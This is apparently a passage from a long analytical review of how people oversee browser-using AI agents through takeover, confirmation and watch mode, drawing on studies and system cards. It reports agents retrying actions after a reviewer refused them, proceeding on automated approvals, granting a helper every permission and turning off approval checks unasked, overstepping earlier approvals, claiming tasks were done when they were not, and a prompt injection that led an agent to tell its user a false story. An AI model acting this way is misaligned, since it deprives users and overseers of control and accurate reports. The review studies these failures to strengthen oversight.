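- **Correcting errors:** The agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or repeated the same useless action. In one session, it chose a location filter before it had finished the product search.
- **Preferences:** The agent ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100, or the user had left something out. Some people realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.
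- **Difficult websites:** The agent struggled with menus, CAPTCHAs or pages that had not loaded properly. Some users also took over in advance, to prevent a mistake that they might not be able to undo.

The paper doesn't give a count for each reason, so it can't show whether people mostly fix errors or change their minds. The toothpaste example complicates any attempt to make agents ask at the right time, because the user did not know there was anything to ask about until the agent had started.

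To compare the participants, the researchers measured how often each one intervened, how much of the work they did, how late in the task they did it, and how often they handed control back. They counted a handback if the agent took at least one more action after the person had finished. A standard clustering method then sorted the participants into four styles:

| Style | When the user intervenes | What happens next |
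|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The user tends to finish the task alone |
| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | The user and the agent alternate |
| Hands-off | Almost never | The agent does nearly everything |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The user usually hands control back |

Guo and colleagues describe these groups as distinct and stable, but their method produces as many groups as the researchers request, and they requested four from only 20 people. The styles are a useful description of this sample, but another sample might divide differently. Hands-on and collaborative users also took over the browser, so the "takeover" style doesn't cover every takeover.

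The styles matter for safety because a late intervention may come after the harm is done. A hands-off user depends on the agent to ask for help at the right time.

### Four hard cases

If the user is away when the agent needs a login, the task is usually delayed. OpenAI's cloud browser pauses, and the user can take over later from a phone. Google's Gemini Spark can use either the user's own Chrome or a remote browser. If the user's computer is off, it may switch to the remote browser, where it stops when a website requires a login. A basket or reservation may expire during the delay, but the delay doesn't cause a wrong purchase. Leaving in the middle of a takeover can be worse for the task. In Bytebot, the task gets stuck if the user closes the task view without releasing control.

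A user's absence is more dangerous when the agent makes a mistake and doesn't ask for help. Google advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks in Gemini Agent because a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

Running several sessions at once creates a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI advertised that Operator could order a personalised mug on Etsy while booking a campsite. One person can operate only one browser at a time, so the other sessions either wait or continue without close supervision. In the benchmark tasks that Guo and colleagues recorded, people operated the browser for about 24 seconds of an average 117-second session. At that rate, takeovers in five simultaneous sessions would fill one person's time, leaving none to watch for errors. Newer agents probably need less help, but people may respond by running more sessions. Notifications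 can alert people only to problems the agent reports.

Takeover is risky when the login page is fake, because the user is responding to a request from an agent they trust, on a page that the agent chose. A rule against screenshots may also prevent the agent from noticing the deception while the user types. In OpenAI's cloud browser, a separate model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing before the user enters anything, and the user can view the address, a preview of the form and the live page. The design is sensible, but OpenAI's help page gives no figure for how many fake pages it catches.

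In a related test, OpenAI's earlier Atlas browser blocked 5.8% of 103 real phishing attacks, while Chrome and Edge blocked roughly half, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon*. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, and the cloud browser's check is new, so this figure doesn't measure the current product. But even Chrome and Edge missed about half, so a user who can't verify an address should not log in just because the agent asked.

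The hardest errors to catch are those that look like progress, such as putting the wrong size of shoe in the basket. The user can spot the mistake when taking over to pay, but the agent has asked them to enter a card number, not to check the order. Google acknowledges that Gemini in Chrome may report a task as done when it isn't, and may ask the user to take over a step it could normally do itself. People who get needless requests learn to treat takeovers as a chore, and those wrongly told that a task is done have no reason to check it.

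### Predicting when a person should step in

Takeover helps only when somebody knows it is needed. An agent can be designed to hand over control whenever a password is required, but this does not catch a wrong date or a misunderstood instruction. One possible solution is to train a model to predict when the user would want to intervene, and have the agent ask the user at that point.

Guo and colleagues tried this with their recorded sessions. At each step, a model received the session history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and decided whether to ask the user or continue. They left out the hands-off users, who had no interventions to predict. They trained two open models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251 others, including 37 where the user had intervened. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

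| Model | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms | Steps judged correctly | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0.000 |
| Always asks | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.243 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 34 | 187 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
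| Gemma 27B, after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The paper's main result is that training raised the accuracy of two models by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over their untrained versions. Untrained Gemma asked for help at almost every step, so it improved mainly by learning to ask less often. After training, it judged as many steps correctly as a model that never asks. It raised far fewer false alarms than the commercial models, and half of its requests were justified, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

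The timing score is meant to be a fairer measure. It compares each real intervention with the model's requests, using the formula σ(I − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1). I is 1 if the model requests intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, d is the distance in steps of each earlier false alarm, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A perfectly timed request scores 1, but one false alarm two steps earlier lowers the score to about 0.75. As printed, the formula would give 0.68 to a model that never requests intervention, but the researchers report 0, so they presumably scored missed interventions separately. Gemma's lead over Claude Sonnet 4, 0.303 to 0.293, is too small to mean much with 37 interventions.

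The researchers also adapted the smaller of their two trained models to each style of user. The adapted versions generally did best on their own group, but the version trained on hands-on users did better on the takeover group than the version trained on that group. The takeover group's data contained only 11 intervention steps, which may be too few to learn from. All the models in the experiment are old, so a current one might predict interventions better.

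The team put the adapted predictors into a new version of the agent, called PlowPilot, which asked for help only when the predictors indicated that the user would want to intervene. Four of the original participants and 12 new people took part in the follow-up test. Their ratings on six questions, covering matters such as effort, control and speed, averaged 36.8% higher than the original participants' ratings of CowPilot. The average rating for whether the agent made them faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

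Guo and colleagues go too far in attributing the improvement solely to the predictor on the grounds that the underlying agent was the same. They compared the new version's ratings with earlier ones, mostly from different people, and the new version also freed users from watching every step. A version that asked at random, or hardly at all, might have pleased them too. The test measured satisfaction, not how many errors people caught, so it can't show that the predictor made the agent safer.

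A deeper problem with using these predictions as a safeguard is that the model learns from when people actually intervened. If a participant failed to notice that the agent had picked the wrong date, the data records that step as one where the agent should continue. Even a perfect predictor of human intervention would therefore miss the errors that those people missed. To catch them, the model would need training data in which someone had checked the results afterwards and marked where a person should have stepped in.

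## Confirmation before consequential actions

Confirmation requires less of the user than takeover, in which they do part of the work. The agent pauses before a specific action, describes it and waits for approval. It should do this before consequential actions, which change something outside the session, such as a purchase, a sent email or a deletion. OpenAI sometimes uses the word "confirmation" more loosely. Its post about Operator's model gives login details and CAPTCHAs as examples, although the user has to complete those steps, not just approve them.

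### How OpenAI chose the actions

OpenAI began by separating tasks from actions. A task is the user's goal, such as buying a pair of shoes, and actions are the steps towards it, such as searching and placing the order. The company rated both by how much they could harm the user or anyone else, and by how easily someone could reverse that harm. Searching for shoes is harmless, but ordering the wrong pair is a nuisance and costs money until the shop accepts the return, so the policy requires a safeguard at that step.

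Operator's safeguards depended on these ratings. It could search and browse freely, but it had to ask before making a payment, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It was supposed to refuse the riskiest tasks, such as trading stocks or moving money between bank accounts. In a test on artificially generated requests, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it should have refused.

Reversibility is hard to rate because it depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. A user can recreate a deleted calendar event in a minute, but that only helps if they notice the deletion before the appointment.

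Operator also had written instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained and Willison excerpted in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. Operator had to ask the user before "the final step of any task with external side effects", including purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account changes and moving files. It was not supposed to ask before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. A separate rule required it to check with the user before following instructions from emails or websites, so confirmation also served as a defence against prompt injection.

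If the agent asks only at the end, the user gets one request per task instead of a dozen and can check the whole order on the screen. But some tasks have no clear final step. When Operator wrongly removed email labels in bulk, there was no order button to pause at, because a change like that can take effect as soon as the agent clicks. Similarly, a web page can send off what a visitor types into a form before anyone presses "submit". OpenAI's current guidance for developers accounts for this by treating typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, so the typing itself needs the user's approval.

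### A fixed policy and a configurable one

OpenAI at first trained a single confirmation policy into the model. In March 2026, it switched to training its models to follow whatever confirmation policy is in their instructions, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A platform policy covers high-risk actions and applies everywhere. Below it, developers who build products on the model can write their own policy.

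The two levels rely on what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, which sets whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Text on a web page has no authority. A company testing its own online shop could therefore let the agent place dummy orders without asking, and an accounting firm could require approval for every change to a ledger. Neither should be able to turn off the platform policy.

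One benefit is that OpenAI can rewrite instructions much faster than it can retrain a model. In September 2026 it launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Testers playing the part of attackers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy and reports that this dealt with the problems in the scenarios it tested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

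A written policy protects the user only if the model follows it, so each rewritten policy needs its own test. A developer who loosens the wording can't rely on the scores OpenAI obtained with its own version. When GPT-5.4 launched, OpenAI said it could also let users adjust the policy, for example to make it stricter in some areas, but it did not offer this at the time.

Instructions can also turn confirmation off. In a published example of the prompt it used for the OSWorld benchmark, OpenAI gave Operator's model full authority to act and asked it not to seek confirmation, because nobody would be watching. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the model scored 38.1% on OSWorld without this safeguard, whereas the product's confirmation figures are for an agent that stops to ask.

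### Five premises

Confirmation prevents harm only if five things are true:

1. The agent recognises that the action is consequential.
2. It asks before acting.
3. The request truthfully shows what will happen.
4. The person judges the request well.
5. The answer binds the agent.

Suppose the agent has put the wrong size of shoe in the basket. It has to recognise that the next click spends money, stop, and show the user the size it is about to order. The user has to spot the mistake and say no, and the agent then has to not click the order button. If any of these steps fails, the wrong shoes arrive. Whether the user spots the mistake depends on human attention, which tests of the agent can't measure. Such tests have produced at least some public evidence on the other four steps.

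### How often agents ask

Confirmation recall is how often an agent asks for confirmation when it should. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and found an average recall of 92%. The measure combines recognising a risky action with asking about it, so when an agent places an order without asking, recall doesn't show whether it failed to recognise the order button or recognised it and clicked anyway.

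OpenAI has published similar figures for most of its later computer-use models:

| Model | Overall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 92% | not given | not given |
| o3 Operator (May 2025) | 94% | 100% | not given |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| *New version of the test* | | | |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
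| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The scores are not strictly comparable, even within the first group. When OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's original model with one based on its o3 reasoning model, it reran the same test and reported a rise from 92% to 94%. Two months later, in the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave the same two models 90.8% and 92.1%. It also called ChatGPT agent's score of 91.0% an underestimate, because the test had wrongly counted many correct responses as failures. The test changed again with GPT-5.4, and from then on the cards give scores between 0 and 1 without naming the metric, which is presumably recall.

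If the 607 tasks are treated as a random sample, the margin of error on Operator's 92% is about two percentage points either way, which is as large as most of the differences in the overall column. The safest reading is that overall recall has stayed between 91 and 94% for a year and a half, while the models became far better at using computers. Part of the remaining gap may come from errors in the test, and part from borderline cases where it isn't obvious that the agent should ask.

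The scores for critical actions are more reassuring. ChatGPT agent also asked every time before it edited permissions, such as those on a shared document. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions. If real shopping resembles the test, an agent with that score that buys one thing a week would probably make about one purchase a year without asking for confirmation.

None of these figures counts unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall, but its user would soon stop reading its requests. In its guide to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advises developers that the model is more likely than before to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. OpenAI's tests for deceptive behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations also check for unnecessary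 confirmation requests. A published rate of unnecessary requests during computer use would make the recall figures much easier to judge.

### What 92% recall would prevent

Recall alone doesn't give the share of mistakes that confirmation stops, because the person also has to notice them. The simplest estimate multiplies the two:

share of mistakes stopped = confirmation recall × chance that the person notices

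At 92% recall, confirmation stops 92% of mistakes if the person always notices and 46% if they notice half the time.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. By the formula above, a 90% cut would require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes that the agent showed them. OpenAI may have assumed that a confirmation request always stops the mistake, in which case the figure would be the 92% recall, rounded. It may also have given more weight to severe mistakes. Without the calculation, 90% is best read as what confirmation could achieve with a very attentive user.

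All five serious errors in OpenAI's 100-prompt test involved actions that Operator's instructions covered, so confirmation could in principle have caught any of them. If Operator asked for confirmation before 92% of such actions, about 0.4 serious errors per 100 tasks would get through if users noticed every error they were asked to confirm, and 2.7 if they noticed half.

Even this estimate may be too optimistic. It assumes that the agent is as likely to ask when it has made a mistake as when it hasn't, but one misunderstanding can cause both the mistake and the failure to ask. For example, an agent that believes it is saving a draft when it is sending the message has no reason to ask for confirmation.

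### Harmful outcomes with and without a policy

The most useful figures for the GPT-6 generation measure outcomes rather than requests for confirmation. They come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace test, in which Sol and Astra took few or no destructive actions. Each task could be completed safely, and OpenAI ran the models once without a confirmation policy and once with users' default policy.

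| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy cut Sol's harmful outcomes by more than half, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models improved by similar proportions. Unauthorised transactions fell by about 80%. Since the model was the same in both runs, much of the original problem was probably that Sol didn't treat these actions as needing approval, not that it couldn't ask.

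The policy did less to prevent Sol from disclosing data, probably because disclosures are harder to recognise. A payment usually has a clearly labelled button, but an agent can reveal something confidential by sharing a dashboard with a group that shouldn't see it, which looks like ordinary work.

Sol's results also show the limits of a recall score. Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions in the confirmation test, but in the workplace test it still made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases with the policy in place. The tests measure different things, and OpenAI designed the second to provoke mistakes. Still, an agent that reliably asks before clear-cut purchases may go wrong when it has to work out what the user has already authorised.

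Astra gained much less from the policy, mainly because it made so few errors without it. Its overall error rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data disclosure rose slightly. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs with these rates, so differences this small may be noise. Confirmation may have fewer errors to catch as models improve. OpenAI says in its launch post for Astra that combining additional confirmation with automated review improved both models' results further, but it doesn't separate the effect of confirmation from that of review.

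These tests measure what the agent did but not how well a person would have answered the agent, so they are much more relevant to the first two premises than to the fourth.

### Whether the request shows what will happen

The two example confirmation requests that OpenAI published for Operator both leave some details for the user to check on the screen. In one, Operator says it has drafted an email requesting a password reset, names the recipient and asks whether to send it, but doesn't quote the text. In the other, it says it has selected all the emails under a particular Gmail label and is about to delete them, but doesn't say how many there are.

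A confirmation request can also contain a false claim. In OpenAI's survey example, Operator asked the user before acting on the email, but said that the user had requested the survey. The prompt injection failed to make Operator act without asking, but it still led Operator to give false information to the person who was supposed to catch the attack.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, try to remove the model from this step. Their argument is that most confirmations take their wording from the model or from labels on the page, and an attacker who controls the page can influence both. The user may then approve one action while the browser carries out another. The card instead describes the action that the browser is about to perform. It works as follows:

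1. The software labels everything the model reads as coming either from the user or from the page.
2. Before a consequential action, ordinary program code reads the details from the page's underlying structure. These include the type of action, the site that will receive the data, the recipient, the amount and any attached file.
3. The browser displays the details in its own interface, which the page cannot alter. The most prominent button is "Deny".
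4. The card warns of a higher risk if the recipient or the amount does not appear in the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to send or change something.
5. After approval, the software compares the outgoing request with what the user approved, and cancels it if the recipient or the amount has changed.

The researchers built the card into a working browser and compared four conditions across five models. The attacks were designed to divert messages or money, or to make the agent do something the user had not asked for. The legitimate tasks were ordinary actions such as sending a contact form or making an authorised payment.

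| Condition | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed | Requests per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 78% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Ordinary confirmation | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without the source labels (step 1) | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

Ordinary confirmation barely helped, although it interrupted every legitimate task once. The card stopped every attack with about the same number of interruptions and little effect on useful work. A smaller run on GPT-4.1 produced the same pattern. The last row suggests that most of the protection comes from reading the real action and that labelling the text for the model adds little.

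The main limitation is that a program simulated the user, following rules that the researchers had written. Under ordinary confirmation, it rejected an action only if the description mentioned something alarming that was not part of the task, so it always approved actions with harmless-sounding descriptions. With the card, it rejected everything marked as higher risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software caught the attacks, but not whether a tired person on their tenth request of the day would refuse them. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a study with real users.

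The sample is also small. The main experiment had 293 runs, which would include about 40 attacks against the card if the runs were divided evenly. No successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Three of the five models were tested on only part of the test set, and one of them had only seven runs. The paper gives the size of that set as 24 scenarios in most places and ten in one.

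The design has some limits. The software compares the card's details with the user's instruction by matching text, so "pay my landlord" could trigger a needless warning if the instruction doesn't include the landlord's account name. It recognises consequential actions mainly by looking for forms and submit buttons, and as described it might miss a site that places orders another way. It also relies on the page's structure, and the researchers have yet to extend it to agents that work only from screenshots. It doesn't protect the user if the agent gives a wrong answer without changing anything, or if someone persuades the user to enter the attacker's address.

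The card would also do little to catch a wrong pair of shoes at the right price, because it shows the shop and the price but not the size. The approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet at least lists the items. The card is a promising safeguard against deceptive web pages, but an agent's own mistakes are often in details the card doesn't show.

### Whether the answer binds the agent

For confirmation to work, an agent must stop when an action is refused and treat an approval as covering only the approved action. The clearest evidence on refusals comes from Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a second model approves or blocks certain commands. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks, starting each run just after Auto-review had refused an action. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very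 similar. In an updated version of the test, it did so in 7.3% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never tried in either version. The test is only indirect evidence about browsing, because the refusals came from a model and an agent may respond differently to a refusal from its user.

Some agents have also accepted approval that didn't come from the person meant to give it. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its private reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear whether the 27% is of all runs or only those in which Astra asked. The challenges were also very different from everyday browsing.

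An agent can also weaken future confirmations. In one of OpenAI's simulations of past coding work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to watch for failing checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement that it get approval for each action, without asking the user about either change.

Approval can also go out of date between the user's answer and the click. OpenAI's sample code for developers guards against this by checking again, just before it clicks, that the button is still where it was and that the click is still allowed. Irshad and colleagues tested an attack meant to change a payment's recipient after the user had approved it. The attack worked against ordinary confirmation but not against the card. Checks like these don't depend on the model behaving correctly, so they are a firmer basis for this premise than training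 alone.

In longer sessions, an agent must judge how far an earlier approval extends. OpenAI tested this with dots. When something changed partway through a task, dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change was an explicit change of permission. Dots had more trouble keeping track of permissions across a series of related tasks, where they often had to infer from records and context that the limits had changed. With five other tasks between the first and the last, dots overstepped in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of samples, and with ten, in 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, and its examples are fairly mild, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. But a user who answered every request correctly may still find that the agent has applied an earlier approval to something new.

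## Watch mode and whether people notice errors

Confirmation works only when the agent asks for it. Watch mode covers some of the cases in which the agent doesn't ask, by requiring the user to be present so they can step in if it goes wrong.

In Operator, OpenAI applied watch mode to certain websites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email services. The agent paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the session on returning. ChatGPT agent had a stricter version that turned on in sensitive contexts, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. OpenAI didn't say how long a user could be inactive before either agent stopped.

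Watch mode checks only that the user is present, which is the easiest part of supervision. Suppose the agent is about to email a payslip to the wrong Anna. The user may have the page open but be thinking about something else. If they are paying attention, they may read the name and not realise it's the wrong Anna. If they do realise, they still have to stop the agent before it clicks "send". A confirmation request solves that last problem because the agent waits for an answer, whereas watch mode doesn't slow the agent down while the user is there.

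The system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent report no test of how often watching users catch errors. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI measured confirmation recall and manually ran eight tasks that risked exposing private data, and the agent passed all eight. The workplace tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also assess the agent rather than a person supervising it. OpenAI said watch mode covered the one seriously worrying prompt injection that remained in Operator's tests. The agent would therefore have paused if the user had left, but a user who stayed might still have missed the attack.

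### Checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what people notice. It reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool that lets people supervise an agent as it uses a browser. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

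In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could see the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries, a live view of the browser and stored screenshots. They completed 31 attempts, not counting those that ran out of time or hit technical errors, and 16 of the results were wrong.

The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them then got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

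The easiest task, putting a pizza in a restaurant's online basket, went wrong once in nine attempts. In the failed attempt, the agent logged that it had added three items, but the basket contained two. The participant believed the log instead of checking the browser, where the error was visible.

Eight of the 12 participants said they would like to leave the agent running while they did something else and review its work later, which watch mode doesn't allow. But the agent's record was hard to return to because it was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried to make it easier to check.

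In the second study, participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited the evidence for the answer, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the cited text and 15 of 23 with the specification.

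Each summary came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Still, the participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did worst because many of them accepted a wrong answer when the agent's method looked reasonable, even though an agent with a sensible plan can still read the wrong number off the page.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

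For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. The display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with one close to the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

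The counts in this table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Original display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | not given |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
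| Confidence when they rightly accepted an answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the data:

g = c × (average with the new display − average with the original) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, pooled across the two conditions, and c is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. When participants missed an error, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new display. Dividing this by s, which is about 1.34, gives 0.88, and multiplying by c gives a g of about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g for time means people were faster.

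The new display did not help people catch more errors. They made slightly more correct judgements only because they rejected fewer correct answers. They also became more confident in their mistakes. With the original display, people were noticeably less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, that difference disappeared.

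The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers made the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. This is realistic, since an automated version could make the same mistake, but the display therefore repeated some of the errors it was supposed to help people find.

These results are suggestive at best. The interval for speed includes zero, so there may have been no improvement, and the comparison leaves out everyone who missed the error. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors per display. Some people made more than one of these misses, so the misses are not fully independent.

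The study also differs from everyday supervision in ways that could make errors easier or harder to notice. Participants knew they were there to judge the answer, had about five minutes for each one, and could redo the task themselves in a browser. Few people would check a shopping order that carefully. But the questions were chosen to be hard to check from a single screenshot, and a wrong delivery address may be easier to see.

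Even so, the result is relevant to the earlier estimate of how many mistakes confirmation stops. Participants caught 54% of the wrong answers. If users do about as well with confirmation requests, it is more realistic to assume that they notice half of the mistakes than all of them.

Programmers show a similar pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and what they said. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Many had run generic checks that could not reveal the problem, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

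### People and agents on manipulative pages

Many websites contain dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. A common example is a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how agents, people, and people supervising an agent dealt with these designs. They built 16 websites in the style of popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern.

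The first part of the study tested six agents, all now old. Four were general-purpose models working through the Browser Use software, and the other two were Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent. No agent explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 dark patterns. The agents avoided many of the others by accident. GPT-4o, for instance, avoided an emotional sales pitch by choosing the first item with a reasonable price.

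Agents also didn't always fix the problems they recognised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a data-sharing box was already ticked, but left it that way because the task didn't require changing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also detected a duplicate item in the basket and checked out anyway.

Operator did best, avoiding the dark pattern on 11 pages and stopping to ask the user on the other five. Tang and colleagues therefore used it in the second part of the study, in which 22 people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

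Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it at work. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection. The researchers used recordings to avoid long waits and differences between runs, but this meant nobody had to stop a live agent in time.

The table separates the pages where Operator had stopped to ask from the rest. The percentages are the share of people who avoided the dark pattern, and the last row is an average calculated from the published rates.

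| Page | Alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| The other 11 pages | 90% | 98% |

Tang and colleagues' figures show that the avoidance rate was higher with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, tied at 100% in four and lower in two, although they write that supervision reduced people's susceptibility in 14. The average rate across all 16 still rose substantially, from 72% to 85%.

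It is less clear that the gain came from human oversight. On the 11 pages that Operator had handled well by itself, a supervisor watching a similar run needed only to leave it alone. The other five pages are a better test, because Operator had left the decision to the user. On those, supervisors avoided the dark pattern 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone, but they still let it through nearly half of the time. Only 10 to 12 people saw each page in each condition, so the figures for single pages are very rough. For example, the apparent decline for registration is the difference between four people out of 10 and three out of 12.

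Some of the improvement also came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task avoids the dark pattern whether or not the person noticed it, but leaves the task undone.

Supervising the agent made people less aware of the page. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. The difference is small, but participants' comments help explain it. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. One later went back to the website and decided the trash bags the agent had picked might be too small.

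The display added to the problem. Like Operator's real interface, it showed the agent's plan in text beside the live page. Eight participants said they kept switching between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Trying to work out whether the agent picked the cheapest bags leaves less attention for the small print.

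In *SusBench* (2025), another test of dark patterns, 29 people avoided 67.5% of them, about the same as the best of five agents (68.3%). A supervisor who is no better than the agent can still help if the two make different mistakes, but Tang and colleagues found that people and agents struggled with many of the same pages. The agents prioritised finishing the task, while people skimmed the text or accepted registration as normal.

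### Do repeated approvals become automatic?

If people miss errors while watching an agent, it could stop and ask for their approval more often. Critics argue that people soon approve requests without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which can ask dozens or hundreds of times in a session.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission requests from AI agents, only 3 of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. The sample is small and the habits are self-reported, but few people would exaggerate their carelessness.

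*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports involving agents and users' files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because the user had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports don't show how many people turn off approval requests and never have a problem, so they can't be used to estimate how much turning them off raises the risk.

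Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI staff used the company's coding agent, Codex. A sizable minority had permanently approved all commands beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex in unrestricted "yolo" mode.

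Their figures also show why a careful person might stop reading approval requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have required approval under the manual setting, and an automated reviewer rejected seven of those. Someone who approved all 720 without looking would have agreed with the reviewer 99% of the time and had almost no practice at rejecting actions.

A history of approvals is a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A product that relaxes its limits because the user always says yes could be doing so only because the user is tired.

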